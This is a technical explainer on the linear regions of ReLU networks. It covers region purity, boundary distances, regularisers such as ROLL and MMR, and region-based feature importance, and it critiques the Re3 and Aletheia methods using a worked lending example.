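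The three-layer networks in the Re3 experiments have ratios of about 99% for the diabetes survey (an average of 139 training rows per occupied region) and about 46% for spam (an average of 1.9). Purity therefore measures something very different on the two data sets, even though the networks have the same hidden layers.

He and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found ratios near zero in almost every case. Among networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, the ratio was close to 1 for the narrowest and fell to almost 0 as the layer became wider. Longer training and more training images also lowered it. He and colleagues suggest that training on more images makes the network divide the input space more finely, and that this outweighs the tendency of a larger sample to fill the same regions more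 densely.

The regions are much smaller near real images than elsewhere. When He and colleagues fed random points to networks trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8, so many random points shared a region. Average region size over the whole input space is therefore a poor predictor of how many data rows share a formula.

In networks with five hidden layers of 40 units, patterns from the first layer alone gave almost every photograph its own region but matched the classes poorly. Patterns from later layers alone put more photographs into the same region and matched the classes better. An analyst who wants larger groups of similar rows could therefore group them by the last layer's pattern, but rows in the same group may have different formulas.

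Barua and colleagues saw the same fragmentation when they gave networks the raw pixels of MNIST digits. They counted between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. Sattelberg and colleagues observed that networks with many inputs typically have more regions than training examples.

### Regularisation and other training choices

Regularisation changes training to discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights. Barua and colleagues found that it had inconsistent effects on the number of regions. Compared with no regularisation, weight decay hardly changed the count in their shallow networks, while in deeper ones some settings lowered it and others raised it. Smaller weights don't necessarily mean fewer boundaries, because multiplying all of a first-layer unit's weights and its bias by the same positive number doesn't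 move its boundary.

He et al. compared 345 networks on MNIST with and without weight decay, batch normalisation and gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each training step). These techniques had less effect on how the digits were spread over regions than network size, training time or the number of training images did. Barua et al. suggest adding a term to the training loss that directly penalises variety in activation patterns, but none of these experiments has tested this.

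Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, can greatly affect how data spread over regions, even when accuracy is similar. *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region* (2022) compares two networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048 and 128 images. They had similar accuracy, but the number of regions the training images occupied, measured at the last hidden layer, differed greatly.

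The training objective also affects the number and size of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compares four objectives on two interlocking half-moons of points. The ordinary classifier had the most regions, and a self-distillation model, which learns from its own outputs instead of labels, had the largest regions on average. These measurements use a uniform grid of points, so they include regions that contain no data.

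*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (Dhayalkar, 2025) proposes an entropy, also based on grids and volumes, that measures how evenly the volume of the input space is divided among regions. The experiments assume that all regions have equal volume, in which case the entropy is the logarithm of the number of regions. A lemma in the paper states that the entropy is at least log(k + 1), where k is the average number of neighbours per region. With equal volumes this necessarily holds, since no region has more neighbours than there are other regions.

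The lemma can fail when the regions have unequal volumes. If income and debt both range from −10 to 0.6, the lending network has four regions with two neighbours each. Two of the regions fill almost the whole square, so the entropy is only about 0.7, which is less than log 3 (1.10).

An entropy computed from each region's share of the rows, instead of its volume, would be more relevant to attribution. For the 20 applicants, the shares are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the entropy is 1.14. Raising e to this power gives 3.1, the number of regions with equal shares that would have the same entropy.

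Counts from a sample also miss regions that new data would reach. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) therefore examines which activation patterns are likely under a given distribution of inputs. Sampling can't determine this for networks with many hidden units because there are too many possible patterns. The method instead works layer by layer, calculating how often each unit is on and considering only the patterns of the units whose state is most uncertain.

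### Aletheia's region table

The Aletheia package from Sudjianto and colleagues prints one line per occupied region, sorted by size. The lines below come from a network with four hidden layers of 40 units. The data set, CoCircles, has 2,000 simulated points on two concentric circles, with added noise. Each point's class is the circle it belongs to.

| Count | Response mean | Response standard deviation | Local AUC | Global AUC |
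|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.50 |

With classes coded as 0 and 1, the response mean is the share of rows in class 1. Purity is the larger of the two classes' shares, so the region with 60 rows has a purity of 60%. For two classes, the standard deviation can be computed from the mean, and it is 0 exactly when the region has a single class. For a numerical outcome such as a house price, the standard deviation measures how much the outcomes in the region vary.

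AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a score ranks rows. It is the share of pairs, each with one row from each class, in which the row from class 1 has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5. A single-class region has no such pairs, so its local AUC is undefined.

Local AUC measures how well a region's formula ranks the training rows inside that region. The region with 60 rows has 36 from class 1 and 24 from class 0. These form 864 pairs with one row from each class, and the formula ranks 791 of them correctly. The region has low purity because it straddles the boundary between the circles, but its formula separates the classes well there.

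Global AUC measures the same formula's performance on all training rows, including those outside the region. It is near 0.5 here because no straight line separates an inner circle from an outer one. Sudjianto and colleagues call this poor extrapolation strength.

In their network for the FICO credit data, several of the ten largest regions showed the opposite pattern, a weak local AUC and a strong global one. They call this extraordinary extrapolation strength and explain that the formulas in these regions have similar coefficients and that one logistic model fits the data well. The local AUC may also be weak because borrowers in the same region resemble each other and are therefore harder to rank than borrowers from the whole data set. A low local AUC therefore doesn't by itself show that a formula is bad.

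### Class separation or overfitting

Barua and colleagues take pure regions as a sign that the network has separated the classes and learned general patterns, whereas Sudjianto and colleagues take single-class regions as a sign of overfitting and instability caused by too many parameters. Such regions were only 23% of the occupied regions in the latter's home-lending network, which has ten hidden units, but more than half in the three larger networks below. The BostonHouse outcomes are house prices, so its figure refers to regions with a single row, and the table gives its mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better.

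| Data set | Training rows | Occupied regions | Single-class or single-row regions | Training performance | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCircles | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% | AUC 0.922 | AUC 0.932 |
| BostonHouse | 404 | 155 | 52.9% | MSE 0.0022 | MSE 0.0094 |
| FicoHeloc (FICO credit data) | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% | AUC 0.833 | AUC 0.798 |

The results on these three data sets give little support to the idea that single-class regions indicate overfitting. An overfitted network does much worse on test data than on training data, but the CoCircles network did slightly better on test data, even though 84.9% of its regions had a single class. The BostonHouse network had the lowest share of such regions, but its test error was more than four times its training error. This evidence is limited because three data sets are few, and AUC and squared error aren't directly comparable.

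Counting regions doesn't reliably reveal memorisation either. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on digits, some deliberately mislabelled. A network can learn wrong labels only by memorising them. Theory predicted about 96 regions along a line through the input space, one per hidden unit. The counts stayed close to this and rose only slightly when the networks memorised more digits.

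Many single-class regions contain only one row. These make up at least 95% of the single-class regions in the FICO network, which has nearly as many regions as training rows. A region with one row is pure whatever the row's label is, so its purity isn't evidence of class separation.

He et al. found a redundancy ratio near zero on MNIST even in an untrained network. Almost every digit image had its own region, so average purity must have been close to 100%. High purity therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to separate the classes.

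Two networks that compute the same function can even have different purity. The version of the lending network with a second hidden layer gives all 20 applicants the same logits and coefficients as the original. But its extra units switch on or off where the logit is 0, which splits the high-income wedge into two regions, one with the three applicants who repaid and one with the three who defaulted. Average purity rises from 75% to 90%.

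Splitting a region can raise average purity but never lower it, because each piece can use its own most common class. If we instead used one of the region definitions from Stargalla and colleagues that depend only on the function the network computes, both versions of the lending network would have four regions and a purity of 75%. But such regions are much harder to compute from the weights.

Sudjianto and colleagues make a stronger point when they question whether formulas in small regions are reliable. A lender can't check three dozen coefficients against the outcome of one borrower. But neighbouring regions share nearly all their weights, so the network didn't fit those coefficients to that borrower alone. In the lending network, the formulas for the low-debt and high-income wedges differ only in the term from h2, so the ten low-debt applicants also provide some evidence about the high-income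 formula.

### Corrections for small regions

The simplest correction is to set a minimum number of rows. Sudjianto and colleagues use 30 as an example threshold when they merge small groups of regions into larger ones. The table shows how much region size matters when two classes are equally common. The middle column gives the expected purity if labels were random. The last column gives the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval for a region whose rows all have the same class.

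| Rows in the region | Expected purity with random labels | Lower limit if all rows agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 21% |
| 2 | 75% | 34% |
| 5 | 69% | 57% |
| 10 | 62% | 72% |
| 30 | 57% | 89% |

Requiring a minimum number of rows per region can exclude most of the data. In the FICO network, even a minimum of two would leave out about 88% of the training borrowers, so any purity figure needs to come with the share of rows it covers.

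Chance adjustment keeps all the regions but subtracts the purity that random labels would produce. To estimate this, a program shuffles the labels among the rows many times, leaves the regions as they are, and averages the resulting purities. The adjusted value is

adjusted purity = (average purity − expected purity) / (1 − expected purity)

The adjusted score is 1 if every region is pure and around 0 if the regions do no better than chance. If every region has one row, the formula gives 0/0, which is appropriate because purity is then uninformative. The adjustment also corrects for common classes. When 95% of a lender's customers repay, most regions will pass a 70% rule even if the regions are unrelated to repayment.

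For the 20 applicants, shuffled labels give an expected purity of 73%, so the observed 75% becomes an adjusted purity of only 0.07, even though the network classifies 90% of the applicants correctly. In the version with the extra layer, the expected purity is 75% and the adjusted purity is 0.60. Adjusting for chance keeps tiny regions from automatically raising the score, but the two networks still get different scores despite making identical predictions.

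Held-out purity is the share of test rows whose class matches the most common class among the training rows in their region. A region with only one training row no longer raises the score unless a test row in that region has the same class. Comparing this score with the network's accuracy on the same test rows shows how much accuracy the formulas add beyond the division into regions.

Test rows in regions without training rows have no training label to compare with, so their share has to be reported too. The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical technique, estimates this share in advance as the fraction of training rows that are alone in their region. For the FICO network, this is at least 88%, so held-out purity would cover roughly one new borrower in eight. The estimate is rough because the method assumes that the regions were fixed beforehand, but training adapted them to the training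 rows.

When nearly every example has its own linear region, measuring how similar activation patterns are is more informative than checking whether they are identical. He et al. tested this with K-nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the classes of the most similar stored examples. It reached accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5% using only the on/off states of the hidden units in five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Such methods did poorly on the patterns of untrained networks, even though nearly every digit had its own region there too.

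## How far from an input its explanation stays valid

A lender may want to use the explanation of an applicant's score to answer what-if questions, such as how the score would change if the applicant paid off some debt. The local linear function gives the exact answer as long as the change doesn't switch any hidden unit. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that does switch one, measured in the units of the input columns.

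### Deriving the boundary distance

Inside a region, every hidden sum is a linear function of the features, z = v·x + a. For a first-layer unit, v is the unit's own list of weights. For a deeper unit, v is the product of the masked weight matrices up to that unit, which is also the gradient of z. Let ‖v‖ be the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Moving the input a distance r in the direction of v changes z by r·‖v‖, and no other direction changes z faster. The sum therefore reaches zero after a distance of |z| / ‖v‖, and the boundary distance is the smallest of these values:

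ρ(x) = minimum over all hidden units of |z| / ‖v‖

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) derived this result independently. The boundaries of deeper units bend outside the region, so |z| / ‖v‖ can be wrong for a unit whose boundary is far from the input. The minimum over all units is still right, because no unit changes state before the nearest boundary. If v is zero, the unit's sum is constant in the region, and a program should skip that unit.

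For the applicant at (2, 0.5), both hidden sums are 1.5 and both weight vectors have length √2, so the distance to the nearest boundary is 1.5 / √2, or about 1.06. One of the two nearest boundary points is (1.25, 1.25), where income is 0.75 lower and debt is 0.75 higher.

This distance is Euclidean, but Croce and colleagues also cover other distance measures. If each feature may change by up to the same amount, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and the applicant's distance is 0.75. If the sizes of the changes are added up across all features, the divisor is the largest of those absolute values, and the distance is 1.5.

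### Changing one feature at a time

Most what-if questions concern a single feature. If only feature j changes, a hidden sum reaches zero after a change of −z / v_j, where z is the sum's current value and v_j is its derivative with respect to feature j. Over all hidden units, the positive and negative changes closest to zero give the range in which the explanation holds. Lee and colleagues find the same range with a binary search. Because regions are convex, they only need to check whether the end of a step has the same activation pattern as the start.

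| Applicant (x1, x2) | Boundary distance | Income alone can fall / rise by | Debt alone can fall / rise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1.06 | 1.5 / any amount | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| (0, −1) | 0.71 | 1 / 2 | any amount / 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.71 | 1 / 2 | 1 / any amount |
| (−1, 0) | 0.71 | any amount / 1 | 1 / 2 |

Suppose the applicant at (2, 0.5) takes on another 0.5 of debt. The local linear function predicts a logit of 2 − 3·1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which exactly matches the network's output. If debt rises by 2 instead, the local function predicts −4.0, but the network returns −3.0 because the applicant has crossed into the high-debt wedge, where h1 is off.

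The lender could have avoided this error by running the network on the altered row, which gives the correct logit in any region. The local function is more useful for questions about many changes at once, such as how much debt the applicant could take on before the logit reaches zero. Solving 2 − 3·x2 + 1.5 = 0 gives a debt of 1.17, an increase of 0.67, which is within the permitted range of 1.5.

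Yes-or-no columns need separate treatment because they can't change gradually. The standard deviation of a column of zeros and ones is at most 0.5, so if the analyst standardises the column, changing the answer moves the input by at least 2. The simplest check is to flip the answer, run the network again and compare the activation patterns. If they match, the same coefficients apply to both answers.

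### The distance to a different decision

The local linear function also gives a distance to the decision boundary, which is the absolute logit divided by the length of the coefficient vector. Croce and colleagues prove that if this distance is no larger than the distance to the linear region's boundary, it is the size of the smallest input change that alters the decision. If it is larger, the distance to the region's boundary is only a lower limit on the change needed.

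For the applicant at (2, 0.5), the distance to the decision boundary is 2 / √10, or 0.63. This is less than the 1.06 to the edge of the applicant's linear region, so the smallest change that brings the logit to zero is a move to (1.8, 1.1). The applicant at (0, −1) has a logit of 2.5 and coefficients of (2, −2), which give an estimated distance of 0.88. The edge of that applicant's region is only 0.71 away, so the estimate isn't reliable. The nearest point where the network's decision changes is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 1.90.

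Croce and colleagues found that ordinary training rarely produces the favourable case. In fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, they could calculate the smallest step that changes the decision this way for 0.02% of test images of handwritten digits, 0.37% of clothing images and 1.12% of traffic sign images.

### Re3's validity curves

Barua and colleagues calculated a boundary distance for each of the 30 iris test flowers. Their "what-if validity" curve plots the share of flowers whose distance exceeds a given step size. The measurements are in standardised units, so a step of 0.5 is half a standard deviation.

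| Hidden layers | Distance exceeded by 90% of flowers | Distance exceeded by 75% | Median distance | Largest distance | Flowers with a distance above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.145 | 1.009 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.109 | 0.726 | 6.7% |

With one hidden layer, 8 of the 30 flowers (26.7%) had a distance above 0.5, meaning they stayed in their regions after a step of that size. In the other two networks, 7 and 2 flowers did. Barua and colleagues conclude that deeper networks have smaller regions and are more fragile. As with the region counts, however, the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of hidden units.

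The curves describe the worst case, because they are computed only from each flower's distance to the nearest boundary of its region. A flower at a distance of 0.3 leaves its region after a step of 0.5 towards that boundary, but it may stay inside if it moves in another direction. The 6.7% is therefore the share of flowers that would stay in their region whatever the direction of the step. More flowers might stay if, for instance, only petal width changed.

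The printed formula also mistakenly divides |z| by the length of the unit's weights in its own layer instead of by the length of v. The two lengths are the same for a first-layer unit, but for a deeper unit the printed formula measures distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs.

A network with one feature x shows the difference. Let the first unit output h = ReLU(10x), let the next layer's unit have sum z = h − 1, and let the input be x = 0.2. The first unit's sum is 2 and its weight is 10, so its distance is 2/10 = 0.2. The second unit's sum and weight are both 1, so the printed formula gives it a distance of 1, and the minimum for the network is 0.2. But in terms of the input, z = 10x − 1, so the second unit switches at x = 0.1 and the true distance to the boundary is 0.1.

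The printed formula can also give too small a distance. If h = ReLU(0.1x) and x = 20, it gives 1, while the true distance is 10. In the lending network with a second hidden layer, it gives too large a distance for the applicant at (2, 0.5), 0.89 instead of 0.63. If Re3's code follows the printed formula, the figures for two and three hidden layers may be too high or too low, and they aren't comparable with those for one layer. The correction needs little extra work, because extracting the local function already produces v.

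Even a correct boundary distance can understate how far an explanation holds. The second hidden layer adds a boundary that reduces the applicant's distance from 1.06 to 0.63, but the coefficients are (1, −3) on both sides of it. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the distance as a lower limit on how far the gradient stays the same. A program can compare the coefficients on the two sides of the nearest boundary to check whether crossing it changes the explanation.

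### Why similar inputs can get different explanations

When an input crosses a boundary and one unit switches on, the coefficients change by v multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to that unit's output. The size of this change doesn't depend on how close the inputs on either side of the boundary are to each other.

Take two applicants on either side of the line where income equals debt:

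| Applicant (x1, x2) | Coefficients | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution | Intercept | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 1.2) | (1, −3) | +1.3 | −3.6 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| (1.2, 1.3) | (−1, −1) | −1.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 | −1.0 |

The two applicants are almost identical and the network predicts default for both, but income counts in favour of one and against the other. Both explanations are exact, yet a lender who sent only the first would mislead the applicant, because a small increase in debt would reverse the effect of income.

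An explanation can change greatly while the prediction stays the same. For each of 1,024 photographs, Lee and colleagues searched for the altered version whose gradient differed most from the original's, changing each pixel by at most 8/256 of its range. An ordinarily trained image classifier changed its predicted label for only 42 of them.

Chu and colleagues tested how consistent explanations are for similar images, using the same samples of 600 clothing images as in their comparison of OpenBox and LIME. They paired each image with its nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance and computed the cosine similarity of the two images' coefficients. Cosine similarity is 1 if the coefficients have the same proportions and signs, and lower otherwise. For the two applicants above, it is 0.45.

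With OpenBox, the similarity was 1 for about half the images, because any two images in the same region have the same coefficients. LIME's similarities were lower overall. Chu and colleagues report that they were significantly lower "on all instances", but their plot can't confirm this for each image because it sorts each method's results separately. Some of LIME's inconsistency comes from drawing new random copies for each image.

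The figure of one half applies to very small networks, with ten hidden units. Chu and colleagues report 78 activation patterns for boots and bags, and 23 for coats and pullovers. In a network that puts nearly every row in its own region, neighbouring rows would rarely share an exact explanation.

High consistency, like stability over random seeds, isn't evidence that an explanation is correct. When neighbouring inputs lie in different regions, a lower consistency score for OpenBox correctly reflects a difference in the network's calculations, and only changing the network would remove that difference.

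### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues designed a training penalty called ROLL (robust local linearity) to increase boundary distances. Maximising |z| / ‖v‖ directly makes training difficult, because the ratio changes abruptly and only the nearest unit receives a training signal. ROLL instead adds the following term to the usual loss, averaged over the hidden units and multiplied by a chosen weight:

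‖v‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first part of the penalty makes each hidden sum change more slowly as the input changes. The second part pushes the sum away from zero, and C sets the balance between the two parts. The penalty doesn't use the labels.

The ROLL experiments used handwritten digits and a four-layer network. The single-pixel column shows how far any one pixel of the median image can change, in either direction, before the image leaves its linear region.

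| Training | Test accuracy | Median boundary distance | Median permitted change in any single pixel | Regions occupied by 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.0530 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.1593 | 8,523 |

The permitted change grew tenfold with no loss in rounded accuracy, and thirtyfold with a loss of one percentage point. This is a large improvement for what-if questions, but it hardly affects how many images share an explanation, since even the third network has 8,523 regions for 10,000 images. Some of those regions also contain similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1 and 7.

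On a speaker-identification task, distances grew about fourfold with accuracy unchanged and twentyfold with accuracy one percentage point lower. Lee and colleagues tuned these settings on the test set, so the accuracy figures may be optimistic. The benefit was much smaller for an 18-layer network trained on photographs. The median of the largest gradient changes Lee and colleagues could find fell by only 6%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

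The penalty requires v for every hidden unit, which is slow to compute with ordinary backpropagation. Lee and colleagues fix the masks, which makes the network linear, and feed it one input of all zeros and one input per feature with a single 1. Subtracting the hidden sums for the all-zero input from those for each of the other inputs gives every v. On the digits, a training step took 312 milliseconds with backpropagation and 27 with this method, compared with 1.3 for ordinary training. Using a random sample of three pixels at each step reduced the time to 3 milliseconds. The diabetes survey has 16 features, so 17 inputs would be enough for the exact calculation.

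Croce and colleagues use a different penalty, the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR). It penalizes an example that is closer than a chosen threshold to the boundary of its linear region, and adds a penalty if the example is too close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. The table compares ordinary training with MMR. "Exact cases" are test images for which the local linear function gives the smallest change to the image that alters the network's decision.

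| Images and network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, MMR | Exact cases, ordinary | Exact cases, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 1.59% | 1.51% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Clothing, one hidden layer | 9.61% | 10.22% | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 12.27% | 11.15% | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6.73% | 7.40% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

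The traffic-sign result in the third row is remarkable, but it didn't hold for the convolutional network. Accuracy can also fall much further when the aim is to guarantee that small changes to every pixel won't alter the decision. In those experiments, MMR raised the test error from 9.5% to 18.1% on clothing images and from 24.6% to 34.6% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Constraints intended to make coefficients readable can also reduce the number of regions. Chu and colleagues trained versions of their small networks for classifying clothing images with non-negative and sparse weights. For boots and bags, the number of patterns fell from 78 to 3, and test accuracy stayed at 99.9%. One region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, so this network was close to an ordinary linear classifier. For coats and pullovers, the number of patterns fell from 23 to 18, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.7%.

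These experiments used images and speech, so they don't show how much accuracy such a penalty would lose on credit or health records. A lender who tries one should also test logistic regression, which uses a single linear function for all applicants. If the network with larger regions is no more accurate than logistic regression, there is little reason to use it.

### Explanations made from a region's conditions

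OpenBox uses a region's inequalities to explain why an input belongs to that region. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) also uses these inequalities to answer "why" and "why not" questions about a network's decisions. The method is meant for control systems, but it applies to any classifier built from linear layers and ReLUs.

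Besides the region's conditions, a "why" explanation requires the predicted class to have the highest score. Like OpenBox, the algorithm removes redundant conditions. It does this by solving one linear program per condition, which finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. For the applicant at (2, 0.5), the added condition is that x1 − 3·x2 + 1.5 is positive. All applicants in the right-hand wedge who meet this condition have the same coefficients and predicted class.

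For a "why not" explanation, the algorithm first checks whether the other class occurs anywhere in the same region. If so, the explanation is the inequality between the two classes' scores. Otherwise, the algorithm tries activation patterns that differ in one unit, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other class occurs. It then returns the conditions that differ between the two regions.

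For the applicant at (0, −1), this search returns an incomplete explanation. The network never predicts default in the low-debt wedge, and the first region where it can is the right-hand wedge, which differs only in h2. The search therefore explains "why not default?" by the fact that income plus debt doesn't exceed 1. But income plus debt is 2 for an applicant at (3, −1), and the network still doesn't predict default, since the logit is 7.5. The explanation also needs the condition on the scores in the new region.

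The search also measures distance by the number of switched units rather than by how much the inputs change, so the first region it finds may require a larger change in income or debt than another region that differs in more units. In the worst case, the number of patterns to check doubles with each additional hidden unit, although Woods and colleagues expect the search to end quickly in practice.

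They suggest giving the lowest and highest value of each feature in the region, which is shorter than a list of inequalities. They obtain these ranges from the region's corners, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Two linear programs per feature would give the same ranges without listing the corners. However, the ranges can include inputs from other regions. In the right-hand wedge, income can be anything above 0.5 and debt can be anything. An applicant at (1, 2) satisfies both ranges but belongs to the high-debt wedge. For a particular applicant, the single-feature ranges calculated earlier are more reliable, provided the other features stay fixed.

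Woods and colleagues present the method without experiments or user tests. They acknowledge that the explanations may not satisfy readers, because each condition can involve every feature and a larger network produces more conditions. They suggest sparse weights as a remedy.

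## Combining regions into feature importance for a whole model

A lender may want to know which features matter most across all its applicants, but applicants in different regions have different formulas. The lender can either condense the formulas into one number per feature or replace them with a smaller set of formulas. Both approaches lose information, and the ranking of the features can depend on how the lender condenses the formulas.

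Suppose 100 applicants fall into the four regions of the lending network and, to keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a region has the same income and debt. Each contribution below is a coefficient times the feature's value.

| Units on | Applicants | (Income, debt) | Coefficients | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 60 | (2, 0.5) | (1, −3) | +2 | −1.5 |
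| only h1 | 25 | (0, −1) | (2, −2) | 0 | +2 |
| only h2 | 10 | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 |
| neither | 5 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

### Averaging contributions over rows

Re3 averages feature contributions within each region to profile that region, and over all test rows to rank features for the whole model. It also counts how often each feature ranks near the top for individual rows.

For the 100 applicants, income's contributions average +1.2 and debt's average −0.6, so income is twice as important by this measure. Debt's average is small only because its positive and negative contributions partly cancel. If we average the absolute values instead, debt ranks first, with 1.6 to income's 1.2. If we count how often each feature makes the largest contribution, income ranks first again, because its contribution is the largest for the 60 applicants in the largest region.

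Barua and colleagues don't state whether they drop the signs. In a logistic regression on standardised columns, each feature's signed contributions to the logit average to zero over the training rows, however large its coefficient, so absolute values are safer for ranking features.

For the iris flowers, the overall averages rank the two petal measurements above the two sepal measurements, but the profiles of single regions differ. In the network with two hidden layers, the largest region, mostly virginica, relies on petal length and width, while the next largest, mostly versicolor, relies on sepal length. Four smaller versicolor regions emphasise sepal width. The overall ranking doesn't show these differences, and Barua and colleagues warn that aggregating can obscure local decisions.

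They also state that Re3 ranks the four iris features in the same order as LIME and SHAP at every depth. But with two hidden layers, its rank correlation with LIME is 0.80, which means that two adjacent features are swapped.

### Testing the top features against the bottom ones

Barua and colleagues compared the top and bottom features using paired t-tests. Each cell below lists Re3's results for one, two and three hidden layers.

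| Data set | Average difference, top minus bottom | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.030, 0.058, 0.102 | 0.151, 0.017, 0.068 |
| Wheat seeds | 0.020, 0.013, 0.011 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.022 |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 | 0.131, 0.077, 0.071 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.026, 0.022, 0.025 | 0.008, 0.003, 0.004 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.025, 0.024, 0.021 | 0.001, 0.001, below 0.001 |

A t-test measures how surprising a difference this large would be if the two groups were alike, but sorting the features into groups by importance guarantees that the groups differ. The same procedure finds a "significant" difference between the five largest and five smallest of the first ten digits of pi (t = 6.5, p = 0.003, with the sorted digits paired in order).

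The iris test also has only two pairs of features. With differences d1 and d2, the t-value is (d1 + d2) / |d1 − d2|, so it depends mostly on how similar the two differences are. Calculated from the published results, the differences were about 0.060 and 0.056 with two hidden layers, and 0.113 and 0.091 with three. The three-layer network separates both pairs more widely, but only the two-layer result is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

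On the wheat and phone data, the features that belong to both groups cancel out of the average difference. For the six phone features, the average difference is the gap between the first and last features divided by five, the number of pairs.

On the wheat and spam data, the average difference shrinks with more layers, although Barua and colleagues conclude that the separation becomes more pronounced in deeper networks. A more informative test would be to retrain the network several times on resampled rows and record how often each feature stays in the top group.

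### Joint importance

Aletheia condenses the coefficients instead of the contributions. For each feature, Sudjianto and colleagues square the coefficient in every occupied region, multiply by the number of training rows in the region, and add up the results:

joint importance of feature j = Σ_r n_r · A_rj² / T

Here n_r is the number of rows in region r, and A_rj is feature j's coefficient in that region. The intercept has its own sum, and T is the total of all these sums, so the importances add up to 1.

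| | Both on (60) | Only h1 (25) | Only h2 (10) | Neither (5) | Sum | Joint importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 540 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 650 | 0.66 |
| Income | 60 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 170 | 0.17 |
| Intercept | 135 | 6.25 | 22.5 | 1.25 | 165 | 0.17 |

Debt is now almost four times as important as income. Squaring gives large coefficients extra weight, so the 25 applicants in the low-debt wedge add more to income's sum than the 60 in the high-income wedge do.

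Squaring also discards the sign of each coefficient. The ten applicants in the high-debt wedge add 10 to income's sum, and they would add the same amount if their coefficient were +1 instead of −1. The average of the unsquared income coefficients is +1.0, which suggests that a higher income helps, although it lowers the score for those ten applicants. Reporting the shares directly is more informative: income helps 85% of the applicants, hurts 10% and makes no difference to 5%.

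Like the coefficients, joint importance depends on the units of the columns. One standard deviation was $20,000 for income and $8,000 for debt. If the lender records income in tens of thousands of dollars and debt in thousands, income's coefficients halve and debt's shrink to an eighth. The sums become 42.5 for income and 10.2 for debt, which makes income about four times as important as debt. If both columns are in single dollars, the coefficients are so small that the intercept gets almost all the importance. Joint importance makes sense only for columns on a common scale, and even then, the choice to standardise affects the result.

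Leaving out the region sizes also changes the importance scores. PiML's *ReLU Neural Network*, a guide to a Python package that now includes most of Aletheia's functions, describes importance as the sum of squared coefficients per feature, scaled to add up to one. If every region counts equally, debt gets 0.70 and income 0.30, compared with 0.79 and 0.21 when regions are weighted by size, still without the intercept. Equal weights would be a poor choice for a network like the one for the FICO credit data, where most regions hold a single borrower.

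A feature can also matter a great deal and still have a joint importance of zero. For example, a health model with one yes-or-no column x for smoking might compute 4·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75). The logit is 0 for non-smokers and 2 for smokers, but it rises only between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, where there are no data points. The slope is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so all the importance goes to the intercept. For yes-or-no columns, it is better to flip the answer in each row, rerun the network and average the absolute changes in the logit.

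### Profile plots and parallel coordinate plots

A single number can't show how a feature's effect varies, so Sudjianto and colleagues also draw a local linear profile, which has one line per region with the feature's coefficient there as its slope. They shift each line to pass through zero at the feature's average value in that region, and plot the distribution of the region's rows underneath. To keep the plot readable, they draw only the largest regions, such as the top 10 or 30.

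Income's profile in the lending network has lines with slopes 1, 2, −1 and 0. The shift removes the intercept and the effects of all other features, so the lines can't be joined to recover the network's output. The regions are intervals that don't overlap when there is only one feature, but with several features they can cover the same range of incomes, and their lines often cross.

A parallel coordinate plot shows all features at once. Each feature has a vertical axis, and each local function is a line that connects its coefficients from one axis to the next. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest three readings:

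- If most of a feature's coefficients are large and have the same sign, the feature is important, and its effect always goes in one direction if all of them share that sign.
- If they are large but have different signs, the feature's own effect is nonlinear or depends on other features.
- If most are close to zero, the feature is unimportant and can be dropped.

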